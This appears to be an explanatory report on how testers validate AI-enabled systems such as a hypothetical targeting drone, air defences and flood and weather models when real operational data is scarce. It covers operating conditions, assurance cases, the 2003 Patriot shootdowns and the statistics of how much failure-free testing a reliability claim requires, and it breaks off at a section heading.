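# Validating AI systems when real operational data is scarce

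## Why real data is scarce and what validation has to show

Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For many artificial intelligence (AI) products, developers can do much of this by watching the product in use. A spam filter processes millions of messages a day, so developers soon find its mistakes. Other AI systems, such as missile defences, flood-warning models and the guidance software of a planetary lander, have no such record. They have to work in conditions that their developers have seldom or never seen, and someone has to judge them before those conditions arise.

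The judges lack operational data, meaning records of the system, or of the events it must handle, under real conditions of use. One example is video that a drone took over a battlefield. Video of hired trucks on a test range and computer-rendered scenes can be useful, but they are not operational data.

In a hypothetical case, a military drone has a recognition function that must identify marked medical vehicles as protected. Its developer claims with 95% confidence that the function misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The evidence is 60 recorded real encounters with no misses, 200 staged encounters on a test range with 3 misses, and 10,000 simulated encounters with a miss rate of 0.4%. The real sample is very small. The simulated miss rate is four times the claimed limit, and nobody yet knows how closely the simulator matches field conditions.

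### Verification, validation and distribution shift

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification requires the hypothetical drone to recognise a red cross one metre wide, on a white panel, in daylight, from 800 metres. A tester can build the panel, fly the drone and count how often it recognises the cross. Validation has to establish whether that ability protects actual ambulances, which may be covered in mud or netting, carry a red crescent instead of a cross, or drive at dusk. The drone could pass verification but fail validation because whoever wrote the specification assumed cleaner vehicles.

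In the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), both words apply to data as well as to systems. Verifying a dataset includes checking that its labels are correct and its examples numerous enough. Validating it means checking that it covers the intended mission and resembles, statistically, what the system will meet there. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean examples they hold back during training to tune the model. Good results on a validation set do not amount to validation in the sense used here.)

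Military testers have long divided their work in a similar way. Developmental testing checks technical specifications, while operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in realistic conditions. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 National Academies chapter on the US Air Force, finds that this two-stage process worked well for some 70 years but fails for AI, where developers retrain and retest continually.

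Retraining is necessary largely because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. This happens, for example, when a recognition function trained on summer photographs is used in snow. The National Academies committee calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will face conditions absent from their training data. Engineers with plentiful operational data can detect the shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, but with 60 encounters they may not notice it.

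### Four reasons for scarcity

Records may be missing because the event is rare, because rehearsing it would be too dangerous or costly, because an adversary hides and adapts, or because the event has never happened. The reason affects how much a longer record would help. A flood forecaster benefits from ten more years of river measurements, but ten-year-old recordings of an enemy's radar may be misleading because the enemy may have changed how it operates.

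Rare natural events do get recorded, but only a few times in any one place, so the obvious remedy is to pool data from many places. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the globe into grid cells and looked for times when a cell broke its own 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone. They acknowledge that one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells at once, so the count somewhat overstates the evidence. Pooling also doesn't change the fact that rare events barely affect an average score. The Department of Defense gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

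Danger and cost can also make data scarce, even when the event could in principle be produced on demand. Nobody fires a live missile at a crewed warship to test its defences. The US Navy has traditionally used an unmanned ship for such close-in trials, but that ship is nearing the end of its service life, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Navy's supersonic target missile still needs the ability to fly the evasive manoeuvres of some real threats, and the Navy needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine.

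The remedies are staged trials, in which testers act out the event under controlled conditions, and simulation. How to combine them is disputed. DOT&E wants validated simulations to supplement live events, which are limited by range safety, security, cost and logistics. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, draws on experience with road vehicles to warn that real-world testing is essential for uncovering latent failures and that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. The two positions are compatible as long as live trials continue. How far simulated results can be trusted depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a system's performance in the simulator and in the world.

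Unlike a flood, an enemy studies the system it faces. It conceals equipment in peacetime and changes tactics after seeing what the system can do, so even a large archive of past encounters can be out of date. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community for operational testing, and that rival states develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, high-fidelity models. Nor is the failure rate fixed, because a weakness that shows up in 1 of 1,000 ordinary encounters may show up in every encounter once an opponent has found it. Testers need intelligence about the opponent, red-team data (test cases made by people or programs trying to cause failure) and a plan to test again, because more records of ordinary encounters will not help much with such weaknesses.

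A first landing on an unvisited moon has no past cases to pool and no opponent to imitate. Engineers can test the altimeter over a desert, the engine in a vacuum chamber, and the guidance software in a simulator built on known physics, but they cannot test the whole descent over the real terrain. The Department of Defense notes that methods exist for checking a simulator against a small set of live tests, but that they cannot show the simulator is accurate under conditions where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Part of the remedy is therefore to claim less, by narrowing the operating conditions or adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system in use and can block its output or switch to a safer mode.

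Many systems have several of these problems at once. The invented drone's record contains few real encounters with medical vehicles, nobody can rehearse such encounters under fire, and an enemy may start painting red crosses on supply trucks.

### Why machine learning makes scarcity worse

Engineers can learn a lot about conventional equipment from a modest number of tests, because a physical system usually has a performance envelope, a set of limits within which its behaviour changes smoothly. For an aircraft, these might be ranges of altitude and speed and the permissible weather. If it handles well at 3,000 metres and at 5,000, engineers can reasonably infer that it handles well at 4,000. They also know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound, and from human factors research that two-way voice communication deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.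 The Department of Defense observes that, for most machine learning, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur.

The reason is in how developers make these systems. They choose a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for "ambulance", so nobody can read the rule and check it. If every ambulance in the training photographs happened to stand on tarmac, the finished function might respond to tarmac. (The Department of Defense treats AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software, which ordinary software tests can handle.)

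Such a function can be brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input sharply changes the output. The hypothetical drone might recognise an ambulance at 500 metres and at 1,000, yet miss it at 740 when a shadow crosses the emblem. Such failures can occur anywhere in the envelope, not just at the edges, where a tester would look for them. They may be impossible to reproduce in practice, because no two flights give the camera exactly the same pixels.

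Design of experiments is a standard statistical method for reducing the number of tests. Testers choose a limited set of conditions and interpolate between them, assuming that performance varies continuously and that the scatter at the tested points bounds the error between them. The Department of Defense warns that, for learned systems, this method tends to overestimate predictability and miss the worst cases. It advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case with sequential tests, using each result to choose the next.

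When data is scarce, a system that learns from examples also has to draw its training and test data from the same few records. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tested a neural network for rapid river forecasting on the historic Mississippi flood of 2011, which was not in its training data. When the developers withheld part of the earlier record, the network severely underpredicted the peak. When they trained it on the full earlier record, including a major flood in 2008, it followed the 2011 event with reasonable accuracy. Holding data back for testing is normally good practice, but here it made the network worse at predicting an extreme flood.

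More examples may not be enough either. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common type of neural network, trained on 196 Swiss river catchments, could not predict flows above a certain ceiling. That ceiling was well below the extremes in the network's own training data. Baste and colleagues trace it to the network's internal structure, which suggests that extra flood records alone might not raise it. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), all five language models tested also underestimated the largest flood on record.

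Learned systems do not always fail on unprecedented events. Zhang and colleagues found that several AI weather models did worse than a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind, although most of them were better on average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair, because those AI models gave a single forecast and their training pushed it towards the mean of the possible outcomes. If an afternoon is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 43 °C, such a model should forecast 39, and it will score badly when a record is set. A single run of a physics model forecasts one of the possible temperatures, which will sometimes be 43.

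Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that issue a range of forecasts. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based range, compared with 9–17% for the better of the two AI systems. After a statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts matched the AI forecasts on this measure, but the AI systems still did better on broader scores for extremes. The comparison is a convincing reply for heat, but it did not test cold or wind. The choice of event also matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events, a much lower threshold than a broken record. A claim that AI fails at extremes can be checked only if it specifies the model, the event and the score.

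Even a sound test result is soon out of date if the developer retrains the model next month, because the test was of the old version. Testers can still draw on established methods. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) holds that the systems-engineering principles behind earlier Air Force equipment apply equally to AI.

### Who judges, and what they decide

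| Who | What they must decide |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the system is ready to hand over, and which known weaknesses to disclose |
| Government tester | What the system can do, how it fails, and how far the evidence supports the claim |
| Civil regulator | Whether a product such as an aircraft meets public safety rules, and with what restrictions |
| Legal reviewer | Whether a state could lawfully use a new weapon, the subject of an Article 36 review under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions |
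| Commander | Whether to use the system on this mission, in these conditions |

These people depend on one another's evidence but do not always receive it. The Department of Defense acknowledges that government testers sometimes cannot query the learned model on its own and must judge it from the behaviour of the whole system. Each part of the department appoints an authority, not necessarily the tester, to accredit simulators, which means officially deciding that a simulator is acceptable for one stated purpose. For autonomous weapons, US policy adds a review before formal development and another before fielding. In the first review, the panel must confirm that there are plans to test under realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. The commander is the last to receive the evidence and may know the least about the tests, but is accountable for how the system is used. If failures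 are scattered through the envelope, a tester will struggle to describe them in terms a commander can act on.

A team first states its claim and the operating conditions, then calculates how much testing the claim needs. Next, it looks for real data from other places, exercises and past events, and fills gaps with synthetic and red-team data. It then measures how far it can trust its simulator and searches for rare failures. If the system is a weapon, lawyers review it. An approving authority then decides whether to release the system and with what limits, and users keep collecting evidence once it is in service.

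## Stating the claim: operating conditions, failures and tolerable rates

To be testable, a claim about an AI system must specify the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the unit for counting failures (per demand, hour or mission), the tolerable failure rate and the required confidence. Operating conditions are the stated environments, targets, threats and users to which the claim applies. Road-vehicle standards call them the operational design domain. The claim that a drone "reliably recognises ambulances" is too vague for any test to refute. If the drone missed an ambulance in fog, the developer could reply that the claim didn't cover fog, and if it missed 1 in 100, the developer could reply that this was reliable enough.

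Official requirements are often vaguer than this. The Department of Defense warns testers about comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans", which don't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or peak or typical performance. It also wants testers to check that a programme can afford to test each requirement, because some are testable in principle but need too many trials. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025), who works for the AI company Scale AI, suggests asking whether a specific system, in a specific context, does its task in line with its users' legal obligations, instead of asking "Can an AI be trustworthy?" That is a better question, but without a failure rate, two honest testers could disagree about the same results.

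### An invented claim, written out

The invented drone looks for military vehicles along roads and sends its operator a list of possible targets. The label "protected" keeps a medical vehicle off that list. Written out, the developer's claim is:

> Within the listed operating conditions, this version of the recognition function fails to label a marked medical vehicle as protected in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.

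An encounter begins when a medical vehicle comes into view within 1,000 metres and ends when the drone sends its list. Each vehicle counts once per encounter, however many images the camera takes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies a similar rule to self-driving cars, counting each decision by a car's safety monitor rather than each camera or laser reading. Counting encounters instead of images can change the failure rate considerably. If the invented drone takes 200 images of an ambulance and misses it in 1 image per 1,000, independently each time, then it will miss the ambulance in at least one image in 18% of encounters. Whether any of those encounters ends in a failure depends on how the function combines the images.

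The claim therefore gives a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails any one time it is called on to act. A rate per hour would suit software that runs continuously, such as the drone's flight control, and a rate per mission would suit a planetary landing.

A failure here is a miss, where the vehicle does not carry the label "protected" when the encounter ends. False alarms, where the function labels an ordinary truck as protected, need a separate limit, because a function that labelled every vehicle as protected would never miss an ambulance but would be useless. Salako and Muhammad show that records which count failures without noting their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

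Someone also has to establish the right answer independently of the drone. If the function misses an ambulance and nobody learns that it was one, the miss is not recorded. The 60 real encounters with no misses are weak evidence unless another source, such as a medical unit's movement log, identified the vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe a related difficulty with cars. When a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether it was necessary.

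The tolerable rate depends on how often the system will be used and how much harm a failure does. If a fleet of these drones is expected to encounter medical vehicles 5,000 times in a campaign, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means about five ambulances on target lists. The government and its commanders have to decide whether that is acceptable. The 95% means that if the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the test would wrongly support the claim no more than 5% of the time. Together, the tolerable rate and the 95% determine how many encounters the testers need.

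### Listing and ranking the conditions

A first list of conditions for the invented drone might have four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, four amounts of dirt over the emblem, three degrees of damage to the vehicle, three emblems (cross, crescent and crystal) and four distances. That makes 2,880 combinations. Even if each of the 60 real encounters had a different combination, they would cover about 2% of the total. Some combinations are impossible and can be removed, but netting and decoys with painted crosses add more. The decoys matter mainly for the limit on false alarms.

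Some cases are ambiguous even to a careful observer. Callahan's example is a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive, and he recommends testing against a library of such cases. Testers have to agree on the right answer to each case before they can score a system's response, and that answer may not be visible in the image.

The list of operating conditions should also include the system's users. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts sea trials of Aegis, a US Navy combat system, in which threats came only from a predictable area and crews could tell from the movements of other aircraft that a test was about to begin. In July 1988, the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the official investigation, the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but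 the crew reported that it was descending. The Navy had learned little from the trials about how a surprised crew would read the display.

Nobody can test every combination equally, so the team has to rank them. One criterion is the consequence of a mistake, which depends partly on whether anyone could correct it. In clear daylight, the invented drone's operator may notice a red cross in the video and take the vehicle off the list. A painted cross may not show up on a thermal camera at night, and then the operator could not see it either. The other criterion is lack of data. Night encounters should rank near the top if the real record has few or none of them, while clean emblems in daylight can wait. The team does not need to test fog too thick for the drone to fly in. When the two criteria conflict, consequence should usually take priority, because missing data about a harmless condition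 matters little.

The team should settle the list of operating conditions before it sees the results. If all three misses on the test range involved muddy emblems, the developer could preserve the claim by deleting mud from the list. That would be legitimate only if users could keep the drone away from muddy ambulances, and they can't control how clean an ambulance is.

### Deriving conditions from recorded data

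Experts usually write the list, but they can leave out combinations that matter. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working backwards from records. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as altitude and speed. The method gives every new situation a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded point, then combines the scores with the formula

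score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the separate closeness scores. A situation that scores 0.5 against each of two recorded points, and 0 against the rest, gets 0.75. The influence of a point reaches further where records are dense and less far where they are sparse. If engineers know that certain situations lie outside the operating conditions, the method shrinks the influence of nearby points until those situations score below a set limit. Finally, it uses records held back from the earlier steps to choose a cut-off score that excludes no more than a chosen share of valid situations.

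One advantage of the method is that it leaves out regions where there is no data. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending, then tested the method on what was left. A simple outer boundary around the remaining records wrongly accepted 55% of points from the missing region. Their method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once they supplied the removed points as counterexamples.

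In the same experiments, the researchers knew the system's true operating conditions and could compare them with the derived ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were within the true conditions. But with the cut-off set to exclude at most 10% of valid situations, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for its horizontal counterpart. The 10% limit holds only for situations drawn from the same source as the records, and the hundreds of thousands of records left large parts of the true conditions uncovered.

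With 60 encounters the problem would be far worse. If none of them happened at night, the derived conditions would exclude night, even if the invented drone has to fly then. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method also keeps unsafe conditions inside the boundary if they appear in the records. Because the method describes the conditions a system has already operated in, it is useful for checking an expert's list and for warning operators when they are leaving those conditions. People still have to add the conditions that nobody has recorded, using weather statistics, intelligence about the enemy and knowledge of how medical units work.

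### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army air defence system, shows what can happen when a system is designed for conditions that differ from those it meets. Its software identified targets using rules written by people, not machine learning, but any developer could make the same mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

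In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery classified a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the classification rules were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

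The rules also relied on friendly aircraft answering an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted challenge, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. An unencrypted mode might have served as a backup, but the battery did not have the codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

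About a week and a half later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars near one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When a false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile, found none and hit the F/A-18.

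Hawley, an engineering psychologist with decades of experience of Patriot, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a government may accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode, but attitudes changed after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

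A US advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board noted that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could cause a shootdown. A claimed error rate also needs a unit, because the same errors can give very different rates. By Hawley's count, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, or 18%. Per sortie, the rate was about 1 in 20,000. If every unit had observed every sortie, the rate would have been less than 1 in a million observations.

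Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could target friendly aircraft. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reports that it did so twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000 and carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in an exercise in April 2002. Ding cites the military analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the problem or added it to crew training. The Defense Science Board was also not surprised by the identification system's poor performance, since many exercises had shown it.

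Other assumptions went untested. In Patriot's main pre-war operational test, testers could examine only one battery at a time because the Pentagon's test office had only one suitable simulator, according to its 2004 review, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal false tracks that arise when several radars work close together. The review recommended testing in exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors.

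Investigators disagreed about what mattered most. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry accepted both points but also listed the broad classification rules, the training and the missing communications as contributory factors. Ding puts more weight on a development process that consulted operators too late, and Hawley on the Army's misplaced trust in automation. These explanations are compatible. If the crew followed its procedures and the software applied its rules, but allies were still killed, then the procedures and rules did not fit the conditions. A better claim for Patriot would have set a limit on how often it could classify a friendly aircraft as a missile in crowded airspace,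 with some transponders broken and several batteries operating together.

### The assurance case

The Army relied on the Patriot system despite warnings from its tests. An assurance case is meant to make such warnings harder to ignore. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with the claim, then gives the reasons the evidence supports it and the doubts that could defeat it, called defeaters. Salako and Muhammad point to Assurance 2.0, an approach to autonomous systems that calls for addressing these doubts explicitly and for continuous updating.

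Road-vehicle standards use similar reasoning. ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards from parts that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that cannot cope with low sun. Patriot's broad classification rules were the sort of problem ISO 21448 addresses, while the Tornado's silent transponder was an ordinary fault. ISO 21448 calls for measures in design, verification and validation, and for further work once the vehicle is in use. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim about an autonomous product.

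For the invented drone, the case would start with the claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. The argument would have to show that the listed conditions match those the drone will meet, that the test encounters represent those conditions, that someone checked the true identity of each vehicle, and that the developer has not changed the software since the tests.

The miss rate on the test range is 1.5%, which, like the simulated rate, is above the limit and casts doubt on the claim. The developer might reply that the staged encounters were unusually hard or the simulated images unrealistic, but would need evidence for either reply, and an unrealistic simulator could not help support the claim. The real encounters also leave room for doubt because they are few and may all have taken place in easy conditions.

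Recording a doubt does not force anyone to resolve it. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the flaw in the identification system, which had appeared in so many exercises, had never received enough support for a lasting fix. An assurance case is effective only if the people who approve the system can withhold approval or restrict its use while a serious doubt remains unresolved.

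## Calculating how much testing a reliability claim needs

To support the claim that the hypothetical drone misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters by testing alone, its developer would need 2,995 independent encounters without a miss, but the real record contains only 60 encounters.

The larger number comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the recognition function misses a medical vehicle with probability p in each encounter, and that the encounters don't affect one another. The chance that it gets one encounter right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A function that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a miss and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a function this bad would get through it no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1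 − confidence and taking natural logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, n is 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

By the rule of three, claiming a failure rate of at most p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p failure-free demands. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists about 3,000 failure-free demands for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

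The rule also works backwards, so n tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is about 3/n or lower. For the invented drone's 60 real encounters, the exact limit is 4.9%, or about 1 miss in 20. Those encounters are too few to distinguish a good function from a fairly bad one, since a function that misses 1 in 100 would get through all 60 without a miss 55% of the time.

### Allowing for misses

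A test that allows no misses can also fail a system that meets the requirement. If the hypothetical drone's true miss rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 28,000.

Testers can make the test fairer by allowing one miss, but they then need about 4,740 encounters for the same confidence. A function that misses 1 in 10,000 would then have a 92% chance of passing, up from 74%. Testers have to choose the rule before they start. If they plan for 2,995 encounters, see one miss and only then extend the test to 4,740, the chance of passing for a function that misses 1 in 1,000 rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

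If the hypothetical drone's true miss rate on the test range were 1 in 1,000, only about 1 in 900 trials of 200 staged encounters would produce three or more misses. The staged results support an upper limit on the miss rate of 3.8% at best, and only for conditions like those on the range.

The developer will presumably try to fix whatever caused the three misses. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the conservative course after a fix is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free tests since then. The fix may have introduced another fault, and there is no limit on the harm a bad fix can do. The argument is even stronger for a learned function, because retraining can alter how it responds to every image, while a programmer's fix may change only a few lines.

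### Very low failure rates

Engineers have sometimes managed to run tests of the required length. Littlewood describes the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. To show with 99% confidence that such software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure, and they ran a test of that size for Sizewell. Earlier tests were intensive but did not statistically represent real demands. Experts concluded from all the evidence that they could support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 10,000 originally required. A review of the wider plant safety case found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

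Aircraft controls would need far more testing than anyone could carry out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers would therefore wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000. A single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure.

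Reliability growth models are meant to reduce this testing, but they can still require impractically long tests. Developers test a program, fix each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls. They then extrapolate the trend to estimate the reliability of the latest version, without testing that version from the beginning. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If a program like this handled 10 inputs per second, the aircraft requirement would mean a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The model predicted that the program would reach this level after developers removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the predicted time to find the last fault ranged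 from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a much slower system, with one input per minute and tests running at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last fault would take 19 to 66 years.

Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds between the 40th and 130th failures. This was less than a fourfold improvement, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

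Redundancy is another shortcut, but the calculation behind it assumes that the redundant functions fail independently. If two recognition functions each missed 1 ambulance in 32, and their misses were independent, they would both miss the same ambulance less than once in 1,000 encounters. Each function would need only 95 encounters without a miss. Littlewood reports experiments in which programs written separately did not fail independently, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. For example, an emblem covered in mud will be hard for both of the invented drone's functions.

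Kalra and Paddock applied the same kind of calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, a developer would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and developers would be unlikely to leave their software unchanged for that long.

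### The chance of a further period without failure

So far, "95% confidence" has referred to how rarely a bad system would pass the test. A commander might instead want to know how likely the drone is to get through the coming campaign without missing an ambulance. To answer that, an assessor needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible miss rates before seeing the test results.

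The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n encounters without a miss is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m encounters without a miss is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system which has already succeeded n times will succeed another m times:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

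When m equals n, the probability is close to one half. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that the same holds for periods of time: after a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, the assessor can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same number again. The invented drone has a 50.4% chance of completing another 60 encounters without a miss, and a 1.2% chance of completing a campaign of 5,000. Even if it had passed the full test of 2,995 encounters, its chance of completing the campaign without a miss would be only 37%.

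A uniform prior assumes that the system is probably very unreliable, although it may look neutral. Before any tests, it implies an average miss rate of 50% and a 0.1% chance that the developer's claim is true. To reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor still needs 2,994 encounters without a miss, only one fewer than before. Bayesian methods reduce testing substantially only when the assessor has other evidence and is willing to turn it into a more favourable prior.

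### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often have evidence such as the record of a similar system or an analysis of how developers built this one. That evidence may justify saying "we are 75% sure the miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower", but it rarely justifies a separate probability for every possible rate. If the assessor uses a convenient mathematical curve to supply the missing probabilities, its shape may determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

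First, the assessor states a partial belief that, with probability θ, the true rate is no higher than a target ε. This target is stricter than the limit b that the claim has to meet. For the invented drone, b is 1 in 1,000, and an assessor might be 75% sure that the rate is no higher than an ε of 1 in 10,000.

Next, the assessor considers every prior consistent with this belief and finds the one that least supports the claim after n tests without a failure. That prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate the belief allows and so the one at which a long run of successes is least likely. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is only just false, so the system could easily have passed many tests by luck.

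Finally, the assessor updates this worst prior using the test results. The probability that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With these numbers, confidence reaches 95% after 2,050 encounters without a miss, compared with 2,995 when the assessor uses no prior evidence. An assessor who starts 90% sure needs only 830, while one who starts 50% sure needs 3,270. The invented drone's 60 real encounters would raise confidence only from 75% to 76%. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the assessor's earlier judgement, which would be hard to defend after 3 misses in 200 on the test range.

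The formula also shows why the method can't start from nothing. If θ is zero, the answer is zero after any number of tests.

A prior is conservative only for a particular claim, because different claims have different worst priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that a system will get through its next m demands without a failure. Suppose the invented drone has passed 2,995 encounters and faces 5,000 more, and the assessor started with the same 75% belief. The prior that was worst for the limit of 1 in 1,000 gives a 59% chance of no misses. If the other 25% of belief is instead placed on a miss rate of about 3 in 10,000, the chance drops to 55%. A drone with that rate could quite easily have passed the earlier test, but would probably miss an ambulance in the next 5,000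 encounters. An assessor who reused the first prior would therefore be too optimistic about the second claim.

### When tests resemble one another

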